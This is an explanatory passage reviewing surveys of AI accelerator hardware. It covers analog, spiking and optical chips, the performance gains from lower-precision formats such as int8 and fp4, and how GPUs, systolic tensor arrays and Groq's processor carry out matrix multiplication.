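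The survey makes a small mistake about two Mythic chips. Reuther and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the M1076 and M1108 measure 76 and 108 square millimeters. But Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor* reports that the M1108 has 108 tiles, so the numbers in the names are tile counts.

### Mythic and Syntiant

Vision Systems Design gives the peak of Mythic's analog M1108 chip as up to 35 TOPS. In the 2021 utilization table, the chip processes 900 images per second on ResNet-50, which the team converted to 3.6 TOPS, or 10% of the peak. Counting each multiply-add as two operations raises that to about 21%, compared with 22% for Groq's chip and 49% for the A100, both of which are digital.

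The smaller M1076 has a claimed peak of 25 TOPS at 3 to 4 watts, according to All About Circuits. That is 6.3 to 8.3 TOPS per watt, well above the 1 TOPS-per-watt diagonal on the survey's chart. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 card, which is digital, is also well above the diagonal, at 5.3 TOPS per watt (400 TOPS at 75 watts).

An early claim by Mythic suggests a similarly modest lead. WikiChip Fuse's *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash* reports about 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiply-add on ResNet-50, including the converters and the digital logic. At about four billion multiply-adds per image, a joule would be enough for roughly 500 images. The Qualcomm card processed about 320 per joule in its 2022 MLPerf run. This compares a company's claim with a benchmark result, and it puts Mythic at some disadvantage, because flash is hard to build in the newest manufacturing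 processes and Mythic has had to use older ones. Even so, a buyer would have seen a gain of perhaps 1.5 times, which is small for a new technology that needs new software.

The memory also limits which networks fit. Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2021) presents the lack of external memory as an advantage, since the chip stores and runs the whole network internally. The chip holds 80 million weights, which is enough for ResNet-50, with about 25 million, but not for large language models, which have billions.

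Syntiant, another American company, makes much smaller chips for recognizing speech. Reuther and colleagues reported in 2020 that its NDP101 used less than 200 microwatts to listen for the wake word in Amazon's Alexa products. The survey's spreadsheet lists 10 milliwatts, more than fifty times as much. Both figures may be right, since a chip uses far less than its peak power while listening for a wake word.

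It is less clear whether Syntiant's chips are analog. The 2025 paper calls them analog in its text but labels them manycore, a digital class, in its table. The table is probably right, because the survey has always listed the NDP101's precision as 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, while it marks Mythic's chips as analog. Syntiant has since added the NDP250, a chip for audio processing and wake words, but its continuing product line probably doesn't show that analog arithmetic is succeeding.

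By late 2026 Mythic was promising far more than its first chips had delivered. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* describes Vanguard, a processor due in 2027 that pairs a digital die with an analog one. The analog die has 30 million computing cells and uses a 28-nanometer process. In March 2026, Microchip announced in *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* that Mythic's next generation of chips, which is not yet on sale, would use flash cells from a Microchip subsidiary. Microchip put the new chips' efficiency at 120 TOPS per watt, 14 to 19 times the M1076's figure.

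Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* goes further and advertises 100 times the performance per watt of a GPU "at system level". A remark by Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, shows how hard that would be. In an interview with Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, he said that the analog part only multiplies matrices, which is 95% of the problem, and that a digital partner has to handle the other 5%. Suppose those shares describe energy on a GPU, and the analog part uses a hundredth of the energy for its share while the rest stays the same. The total is then

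0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.05 = 0.0595

or about 17 times less energy. Even if the multiplications took no energy at all, the gain would stop at 20 times. To reach 100, the digital part would also have to be at least five times as efficient as a GPU.

That helps explain Mythic's interest in Videantis, a German designer of digital processors whose technology runs in the rearview cameras of more than 30 million cars. Mythic says it acquired Videantis in January 2026, though Harold calls the arrangement a partnership.

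Mythic also plans to combine more than a thousand small dies for language models. If each cell holds one weight, 1,024 analog dies would hold about 31 billion weights, enough for a medium-sized model. But the dies would have to exchange data constantly, and in-memory computing was meant to avoid moving data.

Other companies replace flash with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. In 2022 Reuther and colleagues judged that the use of memristors in AI accelerators was still very much in the research phase. The technology has since come closer to commercial use. In October 2026, Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* reported that TetraMem had sent the design of its MLX300 for manufacture and that an earlier chip had passed its tests in silicon. The MLX300 stores up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory and uses a 12-nanometer process,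 much newer than Vanguard's. Its target efficiency is 50 to 80 TOPS per watt.

### Computing with spikes

A spiking neuron outputs brief, identical pulses, as nerve cells do, whereas an ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number. Each spike that arrives adds the weight of its connection to a running total, and when the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike of its own and starts again. Because all spikes are alike, a neuron can convey a value only by how many it sends in a given period or when it sends them. Chips built this way are called neuromorphic, though Reuther and colleagues complained in 2022 that industry used the word so loosely that it could cover nearly every accelerator in their survey.

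Spiking chips could save energy when few neurons are active at once. A neuron with 1,000 inputs on a digital accelerator needs 1,000 multiply-adds. If only 2% of the inputs spike in one time step, a spiking neuron does 20 additions and no multiplications, and the silent inputs use almost no energy. But one time step conveys very little information. If the network needs 50 steps to express its values as spike counts, the neuron does 50 × 20 = 1,000 additions. Additions use less energy than multiplications, so some of the saving remains, but the chip must also deliver each spike to the right neurons and store every running total between steps. The approach therefore suits sensors whose input rarely changes much better than a benchmark that supplies thousands of new photographs each second.

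TrueNorth is the best-known example in the survey. IBM developed it with funding from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to show that digital spiking chips could work. It has a million neurons, and the survey lists it both as a bare chip and as a 44-watt system. Reuther and colleagues reported in 2020 that the chip draws at most 275 milliwatts, about half the spreadsheet's figure. That gives 6.9 TOPS per watt for the chip alone and 0.04 for the system.

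TrueNorth stayed in the 2021 table even though the team dropped other research chips that year, and it was gone by 2022. The 2020 paper credits it with inspiring several companies to develop neuromorphic chips. Eta Compute may have been one of them. It demonstrated its TENSAI chip with spiking networks, but then concluded that spiking chips were not ready for commercial release and brought out a more conventional inference chip.

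Tianjic, a research chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, can run each layer of a network with either spikes or ordinary numbers. Reuther and colleagues report that its designers found a mixture of the two worked best for both accuracy and power in some audio and video models.

Intel took the research further with Loihi, also a digital spiking chip. By 2020 Intel had combined 768 of them to simulate 100 million neurons, or about 130,000 per chip. In 2022 Reuther and colleagues thought Intel probably had the most extensive program to test whether spiking accelerators could succeed commercially. Researchers had tried Loihi on recognizing targets in radar and optical images, analyzing road scenes and processing radio or sound spectra. Loihi has never appeared on the survey's chart. In 2025 the team still counted neuromorphic designs among the technologies whose developers hoped to make them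 competitive with commercial products.

IBM then dropped spikes in its NorthPole inference chip, which, according to the 2025 paper, builds on lessons from the program that produced TrueNorth. NorthPole has 256 cores that do ordinary digital arithmetic in 8, 4 or 2 bits, with four on-chip networks to prevent congestion. The survey lists it as manycore, alongside chips that did not come from neuromorphic research. Like TrueNorth, it places memory next to the processing units in many small cores. This placement saves energy with or without spikes, and it is the brain-inspired feature that has reached the 2025 chart.

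### Multiplying with light

Most optical processors in the survey rely on the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, a device that splits a beam of light into two paths and joins them again. A small heater or voltage on one path shifts the light's phase, which is the position of its wave crests relative to those on the other path. Where the beams meet again, the waves reinforce each other at one exit and cancel at the other, to a degree that depends on the shift. If P is the power of the incoming light and φ the phase difference, an ideal device gives

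first exit: P × cos²(φ/2)

second exit: P × sin²(φ/2)

To multiply, the chip sets P to represent the input and φ to represent the weight. Subtracting the power at the second exit from the power at the first gives P × cos φ, so the weight can have any value from −1 to 1. With an input of 8 milliwatts and a phase difference of 120 degrees, the exits carry 2 and 6 milliwatts. The difference is −4, which is 8 multiplied by a weight of −0.5. Light detectors turn the results into currents, which add up on a wire as they do in Mythic's memory.

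The multiplication happens as the light passes through, with no transistors switching, and several colors of light can use the same device at once. However, the laser, phase shifters and detectors all need power, and the system needs the same kinds of converters as an analog memory chip. Interferometers are also large compared with digital multipliers, and a common design uses 4,096 interferometers for a full 64-by-64 matrix of weights. Between layers, a neural network applies a nonlinear function. Most optical designs do this step electronically, so they have to convert signals between light and electronics at every layer.

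In 2020 Reuther and colleagues listed seven companies that had announced plans for optical AI processing, including Intel and the startups Lightmatter, Lightelligence and LightOn. In 2022 they wrote that all three startups multiplied directly with Mach-Zehnder interferometers. That description is doubtful for LightOn, whose early processors scattered light through a material to multiply by a fixed random matrix. Several optical companies had suggested they would publish performance and power figures later in 2022.

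By 2025 the figures had not come, and the team was still waiting for commercial accelerators from all three startups. It added, "we are assured that they are coming!" Meanwhile, the German company Q.ANT had released one. Reuther and colleagues reported that it can carry out entire chains of inference in light, which would avoid the conversions between layers, and that the company's roadmap shows it expects to match and then exceed conventional chips in speed and energy efficiency within a few years. The first version therefore demonstrates that the method works, but it was still behind conventional chips. The 2025 table does not include it because the team was waiting for its peak speed and power.

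### Is the rule fair to them?

The survey's need for both a peak speed and a peak power, together with its exclusion of research chips, produced the following record.

| Device | Method | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 and M1108 | Analog, in flash memory | On the 2021 chart and still listed in 2025 |
| IBM TrueNorth | Spiking | Listed in 2020 and 2021, gone by 2022 |
| Intel Loihi | Spiking | Discussed in 2020 and 2022, never plotted |
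| Innatera's processor | Spiking | Discussed in 2022; no peak speed or power |
| IBM NorthPole | Digital, without spikes | Listed in 2025 |
| Lightmatter, Lightelligence, LightOn | Optical | Named from 2020 on, never plotted |
| Q.ANT's accelerator | Optical | Released by 2025; peak figures awaited |

The rule seems fair for optical chips. They multiply full matrices, so peak speed means the same for them as for a GPU. A 64-by-64 optical array that accepted a new set of inputs a billion times a second would do 4,096 × 2 × 1 billion operations per second, or 8.2 TOPS. A company could publish the array size, the input rate and the power without revealing how it builds its devices. The team has been willing to estimate figures when it had something to work from, as it did for Cerebras. Missing figures don't prove that a chip is poor, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that some companies prefer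 to keep theirs private, as SambaNova did with a digital chip. But a government buyer can't do much with a processor whose speed and power are unknown.

The objection to measuring chips at peak speed is stronger for spiking chips, because at peak speed every neuron would be firing all the time, which their designers try to avoid. TrueNorth meets the requirement but gets little benefit from it, because its point on the chart leaves out any energy it saves when most neurons are quiet. The chart favors analog chips, because their peak figures count every multiplication in full, however noisy the result, and the chart has no axis for accuracy.

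A fairer test for all these chips would be the energy the whole system needs to process one input on a named network at a stated accuracy. The survey could use something close to this, since it already plots Alibaba's Hanguang and Hailo's first chip at their measured ResNet-50 speeds. Innatera had shared a benchmark demonstration by 2022, according to Reuther and colleagues, but without a power figure, so its processor could not have been plotted even under this more lenient rule.

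## 2022 to 2023: where ten years of performance gains came from

While analog and optical companies tried to replace digital arithmetic, digital chip makers sped it up by using numbers with fewer bits. The 2022 paper by Reuther and colleagues is the only one of the six that estimates how much this helped. That year was another slow one for new products. Companies told the team that a first accelerator took three or four years to develop and a successor two or three.

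Reuther and colleagues collected release dates, fabrication technologies and peak speeds in several number formats for a small group of accelerators, and made two charts covering ten years. The first plots peak speed against release date separately for each format. Speed rose in every format, but by no more than 1.5 orders of magnitude (about 30-fold). The second shows one speed per accelerator, in int8 if the chip supports it and otherwise in its lowest-precision format. Some older chips, such as NVIDIA's K20 and K80, did not support int8, so the gains on this chart include the move to lower-precision formats. The team concluded that much of the decade's improvement came from supporting these formats.

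The 1.5 orders of magnitude convert to a yearly rate as follows:

10^1.5 = 31.6

31.6^(1/10) = 1.41

So within one format, peak speed rose at most 32-fold in ten years. That is 41% a year, or a doubling every two years, the pace usually quoted for Moore's law. The same paper says that Moore's law has ended, which is compatible with this growth because some of the added speed came from chips that draw more power.

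Switching from ordinary fp32 to int8 multiplies this gain. Epoch AI finds that accelerators are on average about 13 times as fast in int8, so the combined gain is 32 times 13, or about 400-fold (2.6 orders of magnitude).

Actual chips show a similar pattern. The speeds in this table come from Epoch AI's data.

| Comparison | Earlier chip (TOPS) | Later chip (TOPS) | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
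| fp32 to fp32 | NVIDIA K20X, 2012 (3.9) | NVIDIA H100, 2022 (67) | 17-fold | 1.2 |
| fp16 to fp16 | NVIDIA P100, 2016 (21) | NVIDIA H100, 2022 (990) | 47-fold | 1.7 |
| int8 to int8 | Google TPU v1, 2015 (92) | NVIDIA H100, 2022 (1,980) | 22-fold | 1.3 |
| fp32 to int8 | NVIDIA K20X, 2012 (3.9) | NVIDIA H100, 2022 (1,980) | about 500-fold | 2.7 |

The 500-fold gain in the last row is the product of a 17-fold gain in fp32 performance and a 30-fold difference between fp32 and int8 on the H100. On a logarithmic scale, the change from fp32 to int8 accounts for slightly more than half of the gain.

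### Why fewer bits make a faster chip

A hardware multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, it multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, then adds the 64 (8 × 8) one-bit products in columns. Each product and each addition needs its own transistors. A 4-bit multiplier has only 16 products, so it needs roughly a quarter of the area and energy.

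Floating-point numbers save even more. They consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a significand that holds the digits. The hardware multiplies only the significands and adds the exponents, and addition takes few resources.

| Format | Total bits | Bits multiplied | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 24 | 576 |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | 121 |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| int8 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
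| fp8 (version with 4 exponent bits) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| fp4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Peak speeds rise less steeply than the last column falls. Slides published by ACM, the computing society, list the A100's peak as 312 TOPS in fp16, 624 in int8 and 1,248 in int4, so each halving of the bits doubles the speed. This is probably because the wires and registers around the multipliers deliver a fixed number of bits per cycle, so they can deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The running sums also stay long when the inputs get shorter.

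Shorter numbers reduce memory traffic in proportion to their length. A model with a billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes in fp32, 1 in int8 and 0.5 in a 4-bit format. The A100 can read about 2 terabytes per second, so loading the weights once takes about 2, 0.5 or 0.25 milliseconds, respectively. This saving has become more valuable over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3.

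Low-energy multipliers are of little use, however, if the chip uses most of its energy on other things. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk to the US National Academies, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2024) put the energy of one fp16 multiply-add at 1.5 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, and the energy of fetching the instruction and its inputs at 30 picojoules. Even a multiplier that used no energy would have saved only about 5%. NVIDIA's tensor cores, which appeared with the V100 in 2017, multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic. Most of the short formats arrived together with such hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the formats and how much from the hardware.

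Denser transistors improve performance in every number format. A newer manufacturing process fits more multipliers into the same area, and each transistor uses less energy when it switches. In a 2026 summary of the 2022 paper, MIT Lincoln Laboratory attributes the gains to denser transistors and lower precision. The paper gives no figure for the transistors' share.

### Rounding errors and scaling factors

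A shorter format can represent fewer values, so the computer has to round more. To make good use of those values, it stores each weight w as a small integer q and keeps one scaling factor s for each group of weights, so that w is approximately s × q.

For example, a 4-bit format that uses the integers from −7 to 7 can store the weights 0.70, −0.41, 0.12 and 0.03. The largest weight should become 7, so s = 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by s and rounding gives 7, −4, 1 and 0, which stand for 0.70, −0.40, 0.10 and 0. The smallest weight rounds to 0, while the others stay close to their original values. In int8, with integers up to 127, the four values become 0.70, −0.408, 0.121 and 0.028.

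One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group inaccurate. If a fifth weight of 7.0 shares the scaling factor, s becomes 1.0, and the original four weights round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. Giving each small block of weights its own factor limits the error to that block. An 8-bit factor for every 16 weights adds half a bit to each, so a 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

The factors barely slow the arithmetic, because the hardware can apply them after adding up a block:

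Σ w × x ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ q_w × q_x

The long sum on the right uses only short integers. NVIDIA tested the idea on a small research chip that used 4-bit numbers and a scaling factor for each short vector. Dally reported that the scaling circuits added 0.8% to the chip's energy use. The chip did 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle in 4 bits and 512 in 8 bits. At its lowest voltage, it reached 95.6 TOPS per watt when half of its inputs were zero.

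Training needs more precision than inference because it changes the weights in tiny steps. Neighboring bf16 numbers near 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds to 1, and the step is lost. Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in a longer format and use the short one for the multiplications.

Inference in int8 usually loses little accuracy. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) compares networks before and after conversion from fp32, with a few sensitive parts kept at 16 bits. The accuracy of the image classifier ConvNext fell from 82.37% to 81.41%, and that of MobileNet version 3 from 74.04% to 73.83%. The score of PointPillar, which finds objects in laser scans, fell from 0.407 to 0.397, while that of the object detector YOLOv5 rose slightly. Most of the conversions needed no retraining, but EfficientNet-B0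 needed retraining with simulated rounding and still lost about one percentage point.

Reuther and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had begun to run flood prediction, molecular dynamics and other simulations on AI accelerators. These programs often need higher numerical precision than neural networks do. A program that needs fp32 throughout gets 67 TOPS from an H100, rather than the 1,980 available at lower precision, so its users saw a gain nearer 17-fold than 500-fold over the decade.

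### From int8 to fp4

In 2019 Reuther and colleagues considered it generally established that int4, int2 and int1 "do not adequately represent model weight parameters" and significantly affect a network's output. Their charts already included a small exception, Syntiant's speech chip, which stored its weights in 4 bits. By 2020 makers of low-power chips mostly quoted int8 speeds, and makers of training hardware quoted 16-bit floating point.

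The case for 4 bits was less settled in the 2022 paper. That paper found int8 adequate for most applications with a reasonable number of classes (categories the network has to tell apart), and it reported continuing discussion about int4 for embedded devices. Maxim's MAX78000, a battery-powered chip drawing at most 30 milliwatts, already accepted weights of 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits. For training, NVIDIA's H100, Intel's Gaudi2 and a future Graphcore chip were going to support fp8.

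Two 8-bit floating-point formats came into use. One has four exponent bits and reaches 448, and the other has five and reaches 57,344 but is less precise. Int8 spaces its values evenly, while floating-point formats place more of them near zero, where most of a network's weights are. This lets them better represent many small values alongside a few large ones. The 4-bit version, fp4, has only 15 different values, from −6 to 6, and depends heavily on scaling factors.

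Designers of low-power chips also began to mix number formats within one network. The 2023 paper by Reuther and colleagues describes the MX3, a chip from the startup MemryX that uses about 1 watt. Users can choose 4, 8 or 16 bits for each layer's weights, while the values passed between layers stay in bf16.

In 2025 Reuther and colleagues still called int8 the default for inference and fp16 or bf16 the default for training, but they reported favorable results from training in fp8 and even fp4, particularly for generative models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly in fp8 in 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in a 4-bit floating-point format.

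The 2019 judgment was therefore wrong about 4 bits in general, though reasonable for the methods of the time. Plain int4 with one scaling factor for a whole layer loses a lot of accuracy. Separate scaling factors for smaller blocks, floating-point values and retraining have since made 4 bits practical for many models. The judgment has held up better for 1 and 2 bits, which few commercial models use.

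Hardware makers have gone further than the 2025 paper suggests. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's B200, announced in 2024, at 4,500 TOPS in int8. It lists the B200's successor, Blackwell Ultra, from August 2025, at 160 TOPS, which is 28 times slower. The 16-bit speed rose slightly, so NVIDIA seems to have given up most of the int8 hardware to make room for fp4.

The survey's chart doesn't show this shift. Reuther's spreadsheet for the 2025 paper has two rows in fp8, both for Tenstorrent cards, and none in fp4. The paper also describes NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as supporting fp4, but NVIDIA's own presentations list no format shorter than 8 bits for it.

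### Comparison with Epoch AI and NVIDIA

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators that researchers had chosen for notable machine learning experiments. Their fp32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 2.6, a rate that gives about a 20-fold gain in ten years. In more recent Epoch AI data, 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, nearly the same pace. The survey's 32-fold gain is higher, as expected, because it is the largest gain in any format, while Epoch's figure is a trend across many chips.

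Epoch also measured how much faster the same chip runs in a shorter number format than in fp32. The average speedups were about 5 times for TF32 (a 19-bit format from NVIDIA), 8 for fp16, 13 for int8 and 18 for int4. A 13-fold gain would take eight or nine years at the usual pace of improvement. These averages leave out chips that were no faster in the shorter format, so they apply only to hardware designed for it. According to Epoch's later data, the new formats and tensor cores together account for about half of the overall improvement since those formats appeared.

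In the survey's 2023 study, the H100 is about 30 times as fast in int8 as in fp32, but in the later data it is 59 times as fast. The difference probably comes from sparsity, the skipping of zero weights, which also seems to have doubled the DGX-A100's listed peak. Slides by Dally give the H100's int8 speed as 2,000 TOPS without sparsity and 4,000 with it.

NVIDIA's account has larger numbers. Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) contains a chart on which the speed of a single chip rises from 3.94 TOPS for the K20X to 4,000 for the H100, about 1,000-fold in ten years. It labels the whole curve int8, although the K20X figure is for fp32. The keynote attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, and 2.5 to better manufacturing. Sparsity provides the remaining factor of 2:

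16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, the remaining factors of 12.5 and 2.5 give a gain of about 31-fold, close to the survey's 32. The match is partly luck, because the survey's figure is a maximum over several companies' chips and the other covers a single company.

| Source | Gain within one format in ten years | Gain from shorter formats |
|---|---|---|
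| Reuther and colleagues, 2022 | at most 32-fold | not calculated |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | about 20-fold | 13-fold for int8, including tensor cores |
| Hot Chips, 2023 | 31-fold, including tensor cores | 16-fold |

All three accounts attribute a large part of the gain to shorter formats, but they differ on what caused the rest. MIT Lincoln Laboratory emphasizes denser transistors, while NVIDIA credits manufacturing with only a factor of 2.5 and its own instructions with a factor of 12.5. NVIDIA has an interest in this explanation, since it designs its chips but other companies manufacture them. Its blog post *Heeding Huang’s Law* contrasts the ingenuity of its engineers with an earlier generation's reliance on the physics of ever smaller chips. The tensor cores also need a great many transistors, and the 2012 manufacturing process would have left much less room for them, so a factor of 2.5 probably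 understates what manufacturing contributed.

The next generation fits the survey's argument even better. In Dally's 2024 version of the chart, the B200 reaches 20,000 TOPS, five times the H100. Moving to fp4 doubled the speed, and joining two large dies into one processor doubled it again. Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 1.2. By Dally's figures, speed had risen 5,000-fold since 2012 and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so each chip used about four times as much power.

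### How far to trust the 1.5

The 2022 paper describes its sample as "a smaller subset" of the accelerators in its table, but doesn't say how many the sample included or how the team chose them. At least two accelerators in the sample, the K20 and K80, aren't in that year's spreadsheet. Adding a single chip to a sample can also change its maximum.

The fp16 row in the first table above exceeds the limit. Reuther's spreadsheet for 2022 lists the P100 at 21,200 GOPS and the H100 at a million, both in fp16 with 32-bit sums. That is a 47-fold gain, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, in about six years instead of ten. Performance rose sixfold from the P100 to the V100, which had tensor cores, and eightfold from the V100 to the H100. The limit holds if the team treated tensor-core fp16 as a separate format, as Epoch does.

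Another exception was the BR100, a GPU that the Chinese company Biren announced a month after the team closed its data in July 2022. Epoch lists it at 260 TOPS in fp32, nearly four times the H100's figure. That is a 67-fold gain over the K20X, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The survey added the BR100 in 2023 but didn't update the trend analysis.

So the limit could easily be 1.2 or 1.8 instead of 1.5, depending on the chips. The broader finding is much more reliable, because Epoch reached it with a larger sample and a published method.

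The survey's newer entries need checking before anyone repeats the analysis with them. The 2025 spreadsheet lists the H100 at 1 million GOPS and the B200 at 4.5 million, both in fp16, which looks like a 4.5-fold gain in one generation. Epoch lists the B200 at 2.2 million in 16 bits, which would make the gain 2.2-fold. The survey's figures probably include sparsity for the B200 but not for the H100.

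### The 2023 update

The 2023 paper added an enlarged chart for each of the five groups of devices but no new trend analysis. Large language models had become famous during the year, but Reuther and colleagues pointed out that companies trained them on the same accelerators as smaller models, just many more of them. Otherwise, they wrote, "not much has changed in the overall trends and landscape."

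Companies kept releasing new products at a steady rate. Years after announcing Ponte Vecchio, its large data center GPU, Intel had released enough figures for the chip to appear on the chart. The startup Esperanto had built a chip with 1,088 small cores for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. Baidu had begun to deploy its second Kunlun chip, which it described as two to three times as fast as the first. Qualcomm had released two systems for robots and driver assistance that compete with NVIDIA's Jetson line.

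The survey lists the Hailo-15, a camera chip from the Israeli company Hailo, at 20,000 GOPS and 2 watts, about 35 times the efficiency of the company's earlier Hailo-8. Part of that difference comes from comparing a peak speed with a measured one, as with NVIDIA's two Jetsons.

Two of the new NVIDIA entries also look wrong. The A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, and the paper says it reportedly has about 70% of the A100's peak performance, but Epoch lists the same 16-bit peak for both. NVIDIA slowed the A800's connections to other chips to meet US export rules, so the 70% may describe groups of cards working together. The 2025 spreadsheet lists the L40, a card for inference and graphics, at 90,500 GOPS in fp16. According to Epoch, that is its fp32 speed, and its tensor cores reach about twice that in fp16.

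## 2025: sorting more than 120 accelerators by architecture

The survey's chart shows how fast an accelerator is and how much power it draws, but not how it works. Two chips plotted at almost the same point can need very different software. By 2025, companies had published enough about their designs for Reuther and colleagues to sort the devices by architecture, which is the way a processor arranges and controls its arithmetic units and memory. The 2025 paper defines seven classes and relabels the survey's accelerators by class.

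A CPU core is the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. A CPU vector engine is an extra unit inside it that applies one instruction to a row of numbers, as the AVX2 instructions did in the 2019 bench test. A GPU runs many copies of a short program at the same time. A tensor array accelerator has one or a few large grids of multiply-add units, while a microcore mesh accelerator has hundreds to about a million small cores on a shared network. Users can reconfigure the circuits of an FPGA. In the paper, an ASIC is a chip that can do only one task.

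| Class | Arithmetic units per core | Cores per processor | Operations per watt | Flexibility | Scheduling | Time to change code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core | 1–4 | 4–64 | Low | Very high | At run time, by instruction | Seconds |
| CPU vector engine | 8–32 | 4–64 | Medium low | Medium low | At run time, by instruction | Seconds |
| GPU | 32–64 | 8–128 | Medium | Medium | At run time, by kernel | Seconds to minutes |
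| Tensor array | 8×8 to 256×256 | 1–4 | High | Medium low | In advance, by kernel | Minutes |
| Microcore mesh | 1–4 | Hundreds to 1 million | High | Medium | In advance, by kernel | Minutes to hours |
| FPGA | Various | Various | High | Low | Fixed | Hours |
| ASIC | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Very high | Very low | Fixed | Months |

A kernel is a short program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The ratings are the team's judgments, and the paper gives no measurements to support them. They don't fully match the paper's description of the classes as a steady progression from flexible to specialized. Vector engines rate below GPUs for flexibility, and microcore meshes rate the same as GPUs, although the text describes GPUs as more flexible than meshes.

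The size ranges are also too narrow for some of the best-known chips. *ADSEQ* (2025), a study that ran spiking neural networks on several kinds of AI hardware, lists NVIDIA's H100 as having 144 cores with 128 fp32 arithmetic units each. The full design has that many cores, while the cards on sale have up to 132 working ones. Both counts exceed the survey's limit for a GPU. Groq's arrays measure 320 by 320 units, but the range for tensor arrays stops at 256 by 256.

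Nearly all the accelerators in the table are GPUs, tensor arrays or microcore meshes. Reuther and colleagues explain why the other classes are rare. CPUs are a poor fit for highly parallel work. Vector engines do better, but they generally can't gather numbers spaced at intervals in memory into one dense row. FPGAs suit embedded products whose developers have already settled on a network. ASICs hardly appear because most buyers want to run several networks on the same hardware.

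### One multiplication on three kinds of chip

A very small layer is enough to show how the three main classes differ. It takes in two numbers and puts out two. The first output uses the weights 2 and 3, and the second uses 1 and 4. With the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), the results are

(1, 2): 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9

(3, 1): 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9 and 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7

This takes eight multiply-adds. A real layer needs millions, in the same pattern.

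On a GPU, the weights and inputs start in memory chips next to the processor. The programmer writes a kernel for one piece of the result, and the GPU runs a copy in each of many threads. Here, four threads could each calculate one output. The thread that calculates the 8 reads the input (1, 2) and the weights 2 and 3, does two multiply-adds and writes the answer back to memory. Two threads use each number, so a well-written kernel first copies the numbers into a small, fast memory that the threads share.

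The compiler fixes the GPU's instructions in advance, but the hardware decides where and when they run. NVIDIA calls the cores of its GPUs multiprocessors. A scheduler gives each group of threads to a multiprocessor that has room for it, and while that group waits for data, the multiprocessor works on another. The hardware also merges memory requests from neighboring threads into wider ones. Because a program doesn't depend on the number of multiprocessors, it can run on the V100, which has 80, or the A100, which has 108. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that NVIDIA has added features in each generation without changing how people program the chips.

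A tensor array keeps each weight in its own multiply-add unit and passes the inputs from unit to unit. Google's TPUs work this way. For the example, a two-by-two array would hold the weights 2 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one clock cycle later. In every cycle, inputs move one unit right and running totals move one unit down. Engineers call this design a systolic array, after the regular pulses of a heartbeat.

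| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 + 1 × 3 = 9 | 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 3 + 1 × 4 = 7 |

The four outputs leave from the bottom row. The chip reads each input number from memory once, and two units use it. In a 256-by-256 array, 256 units would use each number, so the chip would move much less data. But the array needs many inputs to stay busy. In this example, its four units do 8 multiply-adds in four cycles, when they could have done 16. With 1,000 inputs, the same array would need 1,002 cycles and be busy 99.8% of the time.

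*ADSEQ* describes Google's TPU v4 as having two cores, each with four such arrays plus a vector unit and a scalar unit for other operations. Before the program runs, the compiler cuts large matrices into blocks that fit the arrays and decides the order of the blocks.

Groq's processor belongs to the same class, but almost everything it does is decided before the program runs. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a chip with four arrays and about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory. It can load all 409,600 weights into the arrays in less than 40 cycles. The chip has no caches, which in other processors keep copies of recently used data and make memory access times hard to predict. Data flows east and west across the chip while instructions move north, and the compiler has to schedule each instruction to meet its data at the right unit in the right cycle. It does this for 144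 separate instruction queues, inserting pauses wherever one has to wait.

The compiler can plan so exactly because each instruction takes a known number of cycles:

T = N + d + δ

N is the number of tiles (small sections of the chip) that the instruction passes through, d is the time the operation takes, and δ is the time the result takes to travel to the next unit. With 20 tiles, an operation of 4 cycles and a travel time of 10 cycles, T is 34 cycles on every run.

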